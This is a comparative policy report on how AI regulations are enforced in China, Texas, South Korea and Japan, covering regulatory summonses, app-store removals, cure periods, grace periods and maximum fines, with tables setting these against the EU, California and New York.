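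Other agencies also act against AI companies. In September 2025, police penalised a training-data supplier for processing facial data without first assessing the privacy risks. They applied the Personal Information Protection Law and ordered the company to correct the problem, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including those two chatbots, for collecting personal data illegally. The industry ministry and local communications offices publish similar lists for apps of all kinds, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

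App stores carry out many of these decisions. Google's store does not operate in mainland China, so phone makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo run the main stores for Android phones. According to the CAC's July notice, Huawei now checks whether a generative AI app has completed its registration and whether it labels its output. The phone makers also retest apps they have already accepted.

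### The regulatory summons

The regulatory summons, in which officials call in a company's head for a warning talk, has legal bases besides the Cybersecurity Law. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar provision for risks to personal data, and the CAC issued detailed rules in 2015 for summoning online news services. Under those rules, a company that keeps breaking the law after several summonses faces heavier penalties.

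A summons is a convenient first step because the Administrative Penalty Law does not list it as a penalty, so officials can issue one without the notice and opportunity for defence required before a fine. Companies have good reason to cooperate because they need the same regulator to register their next product. A summons can also support a later penalty. If regulators suspend a service because the company refused to correct a violation, the company can hardly claim it did not know what they wanted.

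Officials also use a milder step: urging a company to inspect itself. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that they did this with Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of China's best-known chatbots, which had to get better at blocking material harmful to minors. In its notice of 2 September 2026, the CAC describes the same companies as responding "actively" to its campaign. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company improved voluntarily or was instructed to.

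A summons does not guarantee lasting change. In June 2025, Shanghai's CAC office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app that had generated harmful content involving minors. When reporters from the *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested Zhumengdao and other companion apps the following spring, they found youth modes that users could skip with one tap and characters that made sexual suggestions (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026). Zhumengdao later added an age check that requires adults to verify their identity.

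### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the CAC published the case of an app from Zhejiang that let users swap faces in photos and videos. The company had not carried out the required safety assessment or clearly labelled the results. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC cited the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, recommendation algorithms and security assessments. It then ordered app stores to remove the app. The firm's summary does not mention an earlier warning or correction period, or say whether the app returned.

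Shanghai's regulators followed the written ladder more closely that autumn. They had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in violation of the rules, and reinspected 26 websites they had previously told to withdraw certain functions. Three websites refused to correct their violations, so the regulators imposed their first penalties under the Interim Measures. Five others were first offenders. Some had skipped the security assessment and some offered to ghostwrite academic papers. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the regulators did not penalise these five, but had them withdraw the functions and helped them register.

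In December 2025, regulators in Chongqing's Rongchang district investigated an AI platform whose chat function had produced prohibited material. They penalised the operator both for failing to block the material and for not setting up the required cybersecurity and content moderation systems, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Under the Cybersecurity Law, an operator can therefore be liable for weak internal controls even if it removes each illegal answer once somebody finds it.

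On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced action over three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok: the video editor Jianying (CapCut outside China), the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Officials summoned the operators for failing to label AI-generated content effectively, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, and told local regulators to deal with the products.

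Officials also ordered ByteDance to correct the problem, issued a warning and penalised the people responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC's statement gave no details, so the public does not know who was penalised or how. None of the reports mentions a suspension. The CAC announced the summons, order and warning together, which shows that these steps need not come one at a time.

The CAC had handled labelling failures more severely in November 2025. It summoned the operators of a group of apps, ordered them to fix the problem by a deadline, and had apps removed from stores or taken offline. Bird & Bird's summary does not specify which apps received which treatment, so some may only have had to add labels.

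EchoMe, a companion app from Hangzhou, shows how long a removal can last. After the *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported on it in May 2026, the CAC's office in Yuhang district had the app removed from the stores for correction, as the office confirmed to the newspaper on 28 May. A few days later, EchoMe's manager said a new version was ready to be listed, with identity checks for adults and a youth mode for everyone else. The app was still missing from the stores on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after the office's confirmation. The newspaper does not mention any end date or explanation for the delay from the office.

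Another companion app, MoMood, suspended its entire service on 21 May to comply with the rules. By 14 July it was working again, but users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could talk only to characters that helped them practise English or manage their emotions. MoMood, which announced its own suspension, was back within eight weeks, while EchoMe waited longer for a store listing. This difference gives developers a reason to act first, although two apps are too few to show that doing so helps.

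Regulators have also punished companies for offering foreign models. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the central CAC and local offices penalised several websites in the first half of 2024 for giving users in mainland China access to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer the service in China, so the regulators acted against the local resellers, which they could reach more easily than OpenAI.

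### Campaigns and their counts

Much of this enforcement takes place during campaigns, when the CAC tells offices across the country to concentrate on the same problems for a few months. It began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI at the end of April 2025. The first phase targeted sources of misuse, such as unauthorised apps and weak moderation by platforms, according to CGTN's *China launches crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025). A four-month campaign followed a year later. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists registration and safety reviews of large models among the campaign's targets, alongside disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality content that officials call "digital swill".

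The CAC published totals for both campaigns and for several narrower actions:

| Action | AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase (to June) | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | More than 3,700 |
| Impersonation of public figures in marketing (November 2025) | Not given | More than 8,700 | More than 11,000 |
| Unlabelled AI content (February 2026) | Not given | More than 543,000 | 13,421 |
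| 2026 campaign, first phase (to July) | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase (to September) | More than 2,400 | More than 5.61 million | More than 49,000 |
| Impersonation of public figures (November 2026) | Not given | More than 47,000 | 3,961 |

The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) and Bird & Bird. The February 2026 figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), and the later figures come from the CAC's notices of July, September and 6 November 2026.

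These numbers show that the campaigns reach far beyond a few test cases. They are much weaker evidence of how severely regulators treat AI companies, because the Chinese word for "dealt with", *chuzhi*, can cover anything from a correction to a permanent removal. Xinhua wrote that regulators had "addressed issues with" the 3,500 products in 2025, while Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* describes the same products as removed.

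Most of the products dealt with in the first phase of the 2026 campaign were probably small. By the end of 2025, China had registered 748 generative AI services and another 435 apps or functions built on them, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The campaign's first phase dealt with nearly 12 times as many products. Its count includes agents, which on Chinese chatbot platforms are often characters or assistants that users set up with a name and a few instructions, so removing a thousand of them may affect only one company.

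The regional figures are also difficult to interpret. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai had removed about 2,700 agents and 820,000 posts by 12 June 2025. Eight days later, the CAC gave national totals of 3,500 products and 960,000 items. If both counts used the same definitions, Shanghai accounted for more than three-quarters of the products and about 85% of the content. Either enforcement elsewhere was very light or the offices were counting different things.

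A rising total does not show that violations have become more common or that regulators have become stricter. The number of products rose fourfold between the first phases of the two campaigns, but the second campaign covered more kinds of violation, and there were more AI products to find. Of the two actions on impersonation, the one in 2026 removed about five times as many items but penalised only about a third as many accounts. The CAC does not publish how many products it checked, how many removals were mistakes, or how many offenders came back.

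Platforms also do much of the content and account removal themselves, under pressure from regulators, so the totals mostly measure how platforms treat their users. The number of AI developers that received a warning, an order or a fine would be more useful for judging the escalation ladder, but the CAC's campaign notices do not include it.

### Removal before correction

No official statistics show how often removal comes before a chance to correct. In the Zhejiang case, removal is the only step on record, and EchoMe had to correct its app while it was out of the stores. Only Shanghai's penalties on the three websites clearly follow the order in the Interim Measures, because they came after the companies refused to make a correction. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports formal penalties on four more companies under the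 Interim Measures and the Cybersecurity Law, so regulators do use the written ladder, at least for small providers.

Removing an app before allowing time for correction may be lawful. Regulators may skip the correction period in serious cases, and the rules on mobile apps require stores to act against apps that break the law. Stores' contracts with developers also let them remove apps. In the Zhejiang case, the CAC told the stores to act under both the rules and these contracts.

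For the developer, though, the legal route affects how it can contest the action. If a regulator suspends a service as a penalty, the developer can defend itself before the decision and challenge it afterwards. If a store removes the app at the regulator's request, the developer may not receive a decision addressed to it. It could complain to the store or try to challenge the instruction in court, but a court might decide that the instruction concerned only the store. But removal can be milder than suspension, because people who have already installed the app may be able to keep using it.

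Published accounts of these cases do not mention any company seeking administrative review or going to court. Companies may accept the findings, or they may find it quicker to correct an app than to contest them, so the lack of reported appeals is weak evidence that regulators usually get these decisions right.

Other companies cannot learn much from the notices either. In September 2026, the CAC described several platforms whose agents produced pornographic material, but replaced most of the characters in the platforms' names with asterisks. It said those that refused to correct the problem would face a warning, a fine, removal or closure, but did not say which had refused or what had happened to them.

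### Speed, discretion and vague rules

The strongest evidence for this system is its speed. Yuhang's regulators got EchoMe removed from app stores within weeks of a newspaper report, while the European Commission took nearly two years to fine X. If an app is sending sexual messages to children, removing it within weeks can matter more than imposing a large fine two years later. Discretion also lets officials treat companies differently for good reasons. Shanghai, for example, helped first offenders and penalised companies that refused to cooperate, which resembles the approach Ayres and Braithwaite describe.

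The ladder can also change what companies do before regulators use it. Just before the rules on human-like companions took effect on 15 July 2026, the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they would close their agent features. Doubao's users had until 15 October to save their conversations. An industry specialist told the *Southern Metropolis Daily* (*AI情感陪伴新规施行在即*, 2026) that the companies had not completed the new safety assessments and preferred to withdraw the features until they had.

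But the closures also support the argument that the system is unpredictable. In an interview with the *National Business Daily* (*AI拟人化新规正式落地*, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the closures on high compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. The rules apply to "continuing emotional interaction", and companies could not tell how much emotion or continuity would count. Xue thought some had therefore chosen to shut down their services.

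Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, similarly told the *Southern Metropolis Daily* that it was safer for a platform to close all user-created agents, because there were too many to easily check which had become companions. The companion rules don't cover agents that look up information or write documents, so users may have lost many harmless tools. Zhang also noted that the rules set no measurable threshold for when a company must intervene because a user is becoming dependent or distressed.

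Xue still saw some merit in China's approach, because it sets requirements for particular uses of AI and leaves the rest alone. Merits & Tree likewise argued that the Zhejiang case made it clear to the industry that companies should assess a face-swapping app and label its output before launching it. Both points are convincing for concrete duties such as labelling videos, because a company can check whether it has complied. They are less convincing for duties that depend on judging "emotional dependence", because a company cannot be sure that a regulator will agree with its judgement.

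Strict enforcement has not solved the problem of children using companion apps. *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a *Beijing News* report published about a month after the rules took effect, describes a girl in her last year of middle school who had three adult accounts and one for minors on the same app. The adult accounts had no time limit and mostly offered her romantic stories. ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, so closing Doubao's agents moved part of the business there.

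### Enforcement over dangerous capabilities

Critics can fairly say that enforcement is aimed mainly at content. The second phase of the 2026 campaign covered fake disaster footage, impersonation, violent images, harm to children and vulgar rewritings of classic novels. Some of these cause serious harm, and the first phase also covered registration, security and the poisoning of training data. But none of the CAC's campaign notices reports a penalty, summons or removal because a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or because it could escape its developer's control.

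Chinese authorities know about these risks. In September 2025, a national cybersecurity centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document prepared under the CAC's guidance. Merits & Tree reports that the new version added a principle on preventing loss of control and put more emphasis on the risks of autonomous AI. The framework recommends precautions but does not create penalties.

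The same centre published the results of a security test that month. It had recruited 559 friendly hackers to look for weaknesses in 15 AI models and products from ten Chinese companies. They found 281 weaknesses, including 177 specific to large models, such as ways to make a model ignore its instructions. The centre responded with recommendations for the industry, and Merits & Tree's account does not mention any penalties. The test looked for flaws that attackers could exploit and did not measure how much damage a capable model could do.

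The CAC's July notice comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities when it praises the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. The company provides this safeguard, and the notice does not suggest that regulators had threatened it with a penalty. Regulators may have raised dangerous capabilities privately with MiniMax or other developers during registration, but public enforcement records would probably not show it.

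## Texas, South Korea and Japan: a chance to correct before any penalty

Companies in Texas and South Korea can correct most violations of their AI laws before they have to pay a penalty. Texas law gives them 60 days to do so. South Korean law requires an order before most fines, and the government has suspended nearly all enforcement for at least a year. Japan's AI law has no fines at all. Several Chinese developers, by contrast, had their products removed from app stores and corrected them afterwards.

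### The steps in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that it applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. The Act has no compute or revenue threshold and no special duties for developers of frontier models.

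Most of the Texas law's bans that apply to private companies depend on intent. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, for example, a company may not intentionally develop an AI system to encourage suicide or crime, or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A few duties apply regardless of intent. For example, healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment.

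Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies. The attorney general must run a web page for consumer complaints and can respond to a complaint made there with a civil investigative demand. This is a written demand for information that does not need a judge's approval. A single complaint is enough, even without reasonable suspicion, as Tech Policy Press points out. The demand can cover the system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. For most of these the company only has to give a description, often a "high-level" one, but the attorney general can ask for any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. The Act does not provide for testing the system.

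If the attorney general concludes that someone has violated the Act, the attorney general sends a written notice naming the provisions concerned and cannot sue before the 60th day after the notice. The recipient can prevent the suit if, before that day, it corrects the violation and sends a written statement confirming that it has done so, documented how, and made any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent another violation.

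If the case does go to court, the penalty depends on the kind of violation:

- 10,000 to 12,000 dollars for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaching the written statement
- 80,000 to 200,000 dollars for each violation that it considers incurable
- 2,000 to 40,000 dollars for each day that a violation continues.

The Act does not define "curable", and a court decides whether a violation was curable only after the attorney general has sued. The attorney general must send a notice and wait 60 days even when the harm cannot be undone. The wait applies to any suit under the Act, including one for an injunction, so the Act offers no urgent measure.

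The court must also presume that a company used reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise. A company is not liable if someone else misused its system, or if it discovered the violation through its own adversarial testing. The testing defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, but the text does not expressly require them to fix what they find. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so an accident during internal testing, like the OpenAI breach of July 2026, would not lead to one.

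A state agency can also suspend or revoke a licence it has issued and impose a penalty of up to 100,000 dollars on the holder, but only if a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action. For a doctor or a lender, losing a licence could be far worse than the civil penalty. A company that only develops AI models usually needs no such licence, so this step rarely affects it.

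The Texas Legislature had no regular session in 2026, and the current text lists no amendment to these provisions. No suit under the Act appears to have become public by early December. The public might not learn of the earlier steps, because the Act does not require the attorney general to publish notices of violation or companies' statements.

Federal policy could also interrupt enforcement. In a signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott tells state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law ever prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

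### One violation, day by day

Suppose a private clinic in Houston starts using an AI system to help diagnose skin cancer and does not tell its patients. The case might develop as follows:

| Date in 2027 | Days since the notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | – | The clinic starts using the system |
| 18 January | – | A patient complains on the attorney general's website |
| 1 February | – | The attorney general sends a civil investigative demand |
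| 1 March | 0 | The attorney general sends a notice of violation |
| 2 March to 29 April | 1 to 59 | The clinic can correct the violation and send its statement |
| 30 April | 60 | The attorney general can sue if the clinic has not done both |

The Act sets only the 60-day period, so the attorney general could take a week or a year to send the notice after a complaint.

To correct the violation, the clinic would probably have to inform the patients it had already treated, add the disclosure to its forms and train its staff. If it did this and sent the statement by 29 April, it would pay nothing, even though it had broken the law for nearly four months. If it sent the statement on 30 April, it could be sued even if it had corrected everything.

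The attorney general might argue that the clinic could not cure the violation, because it had to tell patients no later than the day their treatment began. If a court agreed, the clinic's statement would not block the suit, and the minimum penalty would be $80,000. The clinic could reply that late notice is the only possible cure for a missed disclosure, so the cure period would be useless for this duty if late notice did not count.

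If the clinic ignored the notice and kept the patients uninformed until 29 May, the penalty would depend on how the court counted the days. It would be between $60,000 and $1.2 million for the 30 days from 30 April, when the attorney general could first sue, or between $180,000 and $3.6 million for the 90 days from the notice. The Act does not specify which count is correct, or whether each uninformed patient is a separate violation. If the clinic lost, the attorney general could also recommend that the agencies licensing the clinic and its doctors take action.

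### South Korea: when a fine needs an order first

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties concern generative AI, the largest models and "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, such as medical devices, hiring and loan assessments. The safety duties for the largest models apply only to those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on fundamental rights.

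The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can open a fact-finding investigation if it suspects a violation of the rules on transparency, safety or high-impact AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Officials can then visit the company, examine its records and demand data. If they confirm a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct the practice.

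The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, sets out the sanctions for each duty. Together with the Future of Privacy Forum's account, it shows which failures the ministry can fine immediately:

| Failure | When the ministry can impose a fine |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | At once |
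| Not appointing a representative in South Korea, where a foreign company must have one | At once |
| Not labelling AI-generated output, including deepfakes | Only if the company ignores an order |
| Not taking the required safety measures for high-impact AI | Only if the company ignores an order |
| Not managing the risks of the largest models or reporting on them to the ministry | Only if the company ignores an order |

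Ease of checking explains this division better than the seriousness of the harm does. A company that leaves a notice out of its terms of service can be fined at once, while a hospital supplier with no risk plan for its diagnostic AI can wait for an order and then comply. Officials can easily check whether a notice or a representative exists, but they have to judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. With an order, the company learns what the ministry thinks is missing before it risks a fine.

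The fine is too small to worry a large developer. A foreign company must appoint a representative if, for example, its revenue in the previous year was at least a trillion won, or 662 million dollars at the rate used by the US International Trade Administration. The maximum fine for refusing would be 0.003% of that amount. A smaller foreign company can also come under this duty if it is fined for disobeying an order. The ministry would then have someone in South Korea to contact, which may be more useful to officials than the money.

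South Korea's privacy regulator has taken stronger action under another law. In February 2025, it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of the Personal Information Protection Act.

### The South Korean grace period

South Korea's grace period applies to every company at once, whereas a cure period starts when a particular company receives a notice. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period now also covers investigations and corrective orders. The ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life, human rights violations or other serious social issues.

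The grace period will therefore last until at least 22 January 2027, but the ministry has not fixed an end date. BKL, another Korean law firm, reported when the draft rules appeared that the ministry would decide its length after consulting those affected.

Companies had asked for leniency on inspections as well as fines. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. This is plausible, because a small company may have to take engineers off other work to answer officials' questions, which could easily cost it more than a fine of 20,000 dollars.

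Critics thought the government was giving up enforcement before it began. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) described a debate in which one side called the planned regime "effectively unregulated". An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted ministry documents describing the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

No inspection, order or fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Companies have mostly dealt with the ministry through its help desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were still confused about how to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact. The enquiries suggest that at least some companies were trying to comply without the threat of a fine, but they do not show how many succeeded.

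The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reported that the ministry aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. If the guidelines are late, the ministry may have to extend the grace period or start enforcing duties before it has finished explaining their scope.

The National Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, but they mainly concerned government support and public procurement. Some took effect on 22 January 2026 and the rest were due on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The official table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) still lists the articles on investigations and fines.

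안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, the national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones, except in defence and security. Any stronger sanctions are therefore likely to come through an amendment to the Act.

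### Japan: investigation and advice

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has only the mildest enforcement steps. It applies to a broad range of "AI-related technologies", which Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) translates as those that substitute for human abilities such as reasoning and judgment. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and then give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act does not fine those that refuse or let the government order a company to change its product.

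In January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider other options, including legal ones, if X did not improve. Several other governments were pressing X at the same time, so the case shows little about how well Japanese advice works by itself. It does show that officials may refer to stronger laws when their own statute allows only persuasion. Japan can still prosecute crimes committed with AI and enforce its privacy and copyright laws when someone uses AI to break them.

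### Whether a chance to correct improves compliance

The best argument for a cure period is that it can get many violations corrected with a letter, which costs far less than a lawsuit and benefits customers sooner. California's privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to correct a violation after a notice. In July 2021, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses his office had notified had acted to comply within that time. The others were still within their 30 days or under investigation. This result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to give companies enough time to comply before each new step.

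Companies also have a fair claim to a warning when a rule is unclear. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a technology policy think tank report, criticised the Korean Act for "broad definitions" and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could constrain innovation. A developer that misjudges whether its system is high-impact may have made an honest mistake. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised South Korea's approach as a model for other countries. AWS benefits from lenient rules, but it also has to deal with different AI laws in many countries, so its complaint about uncertainty deserves some weight.

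Bonta's figure doesn't include businesses that nobody had notified, and a cure period lets those businesses put off complying until the authorities contact them. His predecessor, Xavier Becerra, made this objection in 2019, when he supported a bill to remove what his office called a "free pass" from the privacy law. The bill failed, but the following year voters approved a ballot measure that ended the guaranteed cure period. California's SB 53 has no cure period.

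Suppose a company in Texas earns $50,000 a month from a practice that violates the AI law, and the attorney general discovers it after ten months. The company can correct the practice within 60 days of receiving a notice, pay no penalty and probably keep the $500,000. Doubling the penalties would not change this, because a company that always corrects its violations after a notice never pays them. The penalties only encourage it to act once it has received the notice.

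The Texas cure period is also surprisingly generous for a law that mostly forbids deliberate conduct. A company cannot accidentally develop a system with the intent to discriminate, so the usual defence of cure periods, that companies make mistakes, does not apply here. Yet a company that the attorney general catches doing this can still avoid a penalty by stopping.

A company might even avoid a penalty more than once, because the Act does not limit how often it can use the cure period. A company that repeated the same violation might have breached its written statement, but the penalty for that is at most $12,000, the same as for an ordinary curable violation. Daily penalties could make a long repeat violation much more expensive, if the attorney general discovers it.

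A cure period is least useful when the harm is irreversible. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide and the user dies, changing the chatbot will not undo the death. Texas recognises this by setting a higher penalty for violations that cannot be cured, but the attorney general must still wait 60 days before asking a court to stop the developer under the Act. The chatbot could harm other users during that time. South Korea's exception for loss of life allows officials to act during the grace period, but probably only after somebody has died.

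The Texas attorney general can sometimes avoid the delay by using an older law, as Bonta did against OpenAI. The state's general consumer law requires only seven days' notice before a suit, except in urgent cases. Its biometric privacy law has no cure period and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. But these laws cover only some of the conduct the AI law forbids, such as deceiving consumers or recording their faces without consent.

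Legislators can also limit a cure period. The July 2025 version of SB 53 offered one only for a first violation that was neither knowing nor dangerous. Connecticut's privacy law guaranteed companies a 60-day cure period only until the end of 2024, and since then the attorney general has decided case by case whether to allow one. The temporary guarantee gave companies time to learn the new rules. Texas legislators could adopt either limit in their next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

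## The ladders side by side

The six ladders differ in many ways, including the 60-day cure period in Texas. The table compares them as they stood on 6 December 2026. Unless a cell names another law, it describes only the AI law, which for China means the Interim Measures. Japan is omitted because its AI Promotion Act provides for nothing stronger than investigation and advice.

| | EU | California | New York | China | Texas | South Korea |
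|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal step | Information request | Lawsuit | Lawsuit, or a daily fine for not registering | Warning and correction order | Written demand for information | Investigation |
| Who decides on a penalty | Commission | Court | Court; DIGIT for registration fines | Regulator | Court | Science ministry |
| Binding order to correct | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only from a court | Yes |
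| Chance to correct before a penalty | Not guaranteed | None | None before a lawsuit | Yes, unless the case is serious | 60 days | An order comes before most fines |
| Urgent powers | Interim measures, on a disputed legal basis | None | None | Immediate suspension in serious cases | None | No separate power |
| Power to stop a model or service | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None | Suspension; closure under the Cybersecurity Law | Court injunction | Order to stop the violation |
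| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None; 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Furthest step made public | Information requests | None; lawsuit under older laws | Not yet in force | Formal penalties and app removals | None | None; grace period |

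### Several steps or one lawsuit

The European Commission, China's regulators and South Korea's science ministry can question a company, give it orders and fine it on their own authority, and a company that disagrees has to challenge the decision. The Texas attorney general can demand information and send a notice of violation, but needs a court to go further. Under California's SB 53, the only enforcement step is a lawsuit, provided for in a two-sentence penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

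This makes the last row of the table easy to misread. The Commission sent information requests, its mildest formal step, three weeks after its powers began. SB 53 gives California's attorney general nothing that mild, so he has to be ready for court before he can use the act at all, and nobody has publicly enforced it in the eleven months since it took effect. Only China has a public record of penalties imposed under its AI rules.

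China also has far more enforcers. The CAC has offices down to the district level, so it can handle many more cases than the single office that supervises every model provider in the EU. Christoph considers the EU's single office an advantage, because the 27 national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law have been slow and inconsistent. California also has a single enforcer, and its legislature barred cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot add the missing steps.

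### Stopping a model or a service

Suspension is an ordinary step in China, where it comes straight after the warning and correction order. The European Commission has a similar power over models but had not publicly used it by early December. The final California and New York acts contain no such power.

Chinese regulators usually stop a service, such as a companion app, and the model underneath can keep running in other products. If the Commission withdrew a model, every product in the EU that depended on it would have to switch to another model or stop working. This greater disruption probably explains part of the difference in how often Chinese regulators and the Commission stop anything. When the same company makes both the model and a chatbot, the AI Office can avoid this disruption by acting against the chatbot alone.

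### The same ten violations under each law

Suppose a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion commits ten separate violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty. These totals are upper limits, and real penalties would probably be much lower.

| Law | Assumption | Maximum total | Time in which the company earns that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission imposes one fine for all ten | $600 million | 11 days |
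| New York's RAISE Act | Nine of the ten count as later violations | $28 million | 12 hours |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Regulators impose the top fine ten times | About $15 million | Under 7 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A court counts ten violations | $10 million | Over 4 hours |
| Texas's AI act | A court considers all ten incurable and adds no daily penalties | $2 million | 53 minutes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The ministry fines each violation separately, after any order the act requires | About $200,000 | 5 minutes |

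Several of these totals depend heavily on the assumptions. New York's falls to $10 million if a violation counts as a later one only after a court has penalised an earlier one. In Texas, a company that corrects ten curable violations within 60 days of the notice pays nothing. But if all ten continued for 30 days past that deadline, daily penalties could reach $12 million, more than in California. In South Korea, the company would almost certainly pay nothing during the grace period.

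The EU figure assumes a single fine because Article 101 does not specify how the Commission should combine several violations. Separate fines could in theory exceed $600 million, although the Commission must keep them proportionate. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model, but the current text of Article 101 does not include one.

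China's total depends on which law the company has broken. Ten violations of the Interim Measures alone would bring no fine. But if the company had misused personal data, the limit of 5% of turnover could allow a fine of $1 billion, assuming regulators count worldwide turnover. The law does not specify whether they should. In July 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion at the time, for violations that included breaches of the privacy law.

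Percentage-based fines matter most for the largest companies. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. To reach $600 million, the developer in the example would have to commit 600 violations in California or 201 in New York.

A smaller developer can instead face larger penalties in New York than in the EU. A company with revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for New York's penalties, could owe $28 million there for ten violations, or more than 5% of its revenue. A single EU fine would be capped at about €15 million.

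Legislators can also tie a penalty to a model's computing cost, as they did in the vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum rates as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At those rates, ten violations involving a model that cost $500 million in computing could have led to penalties of $1.4 billion, more than twice the EU's maximum in the example. Late paperwork would not have qualified for these penalties.

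### Larger totals and faster action under older laws

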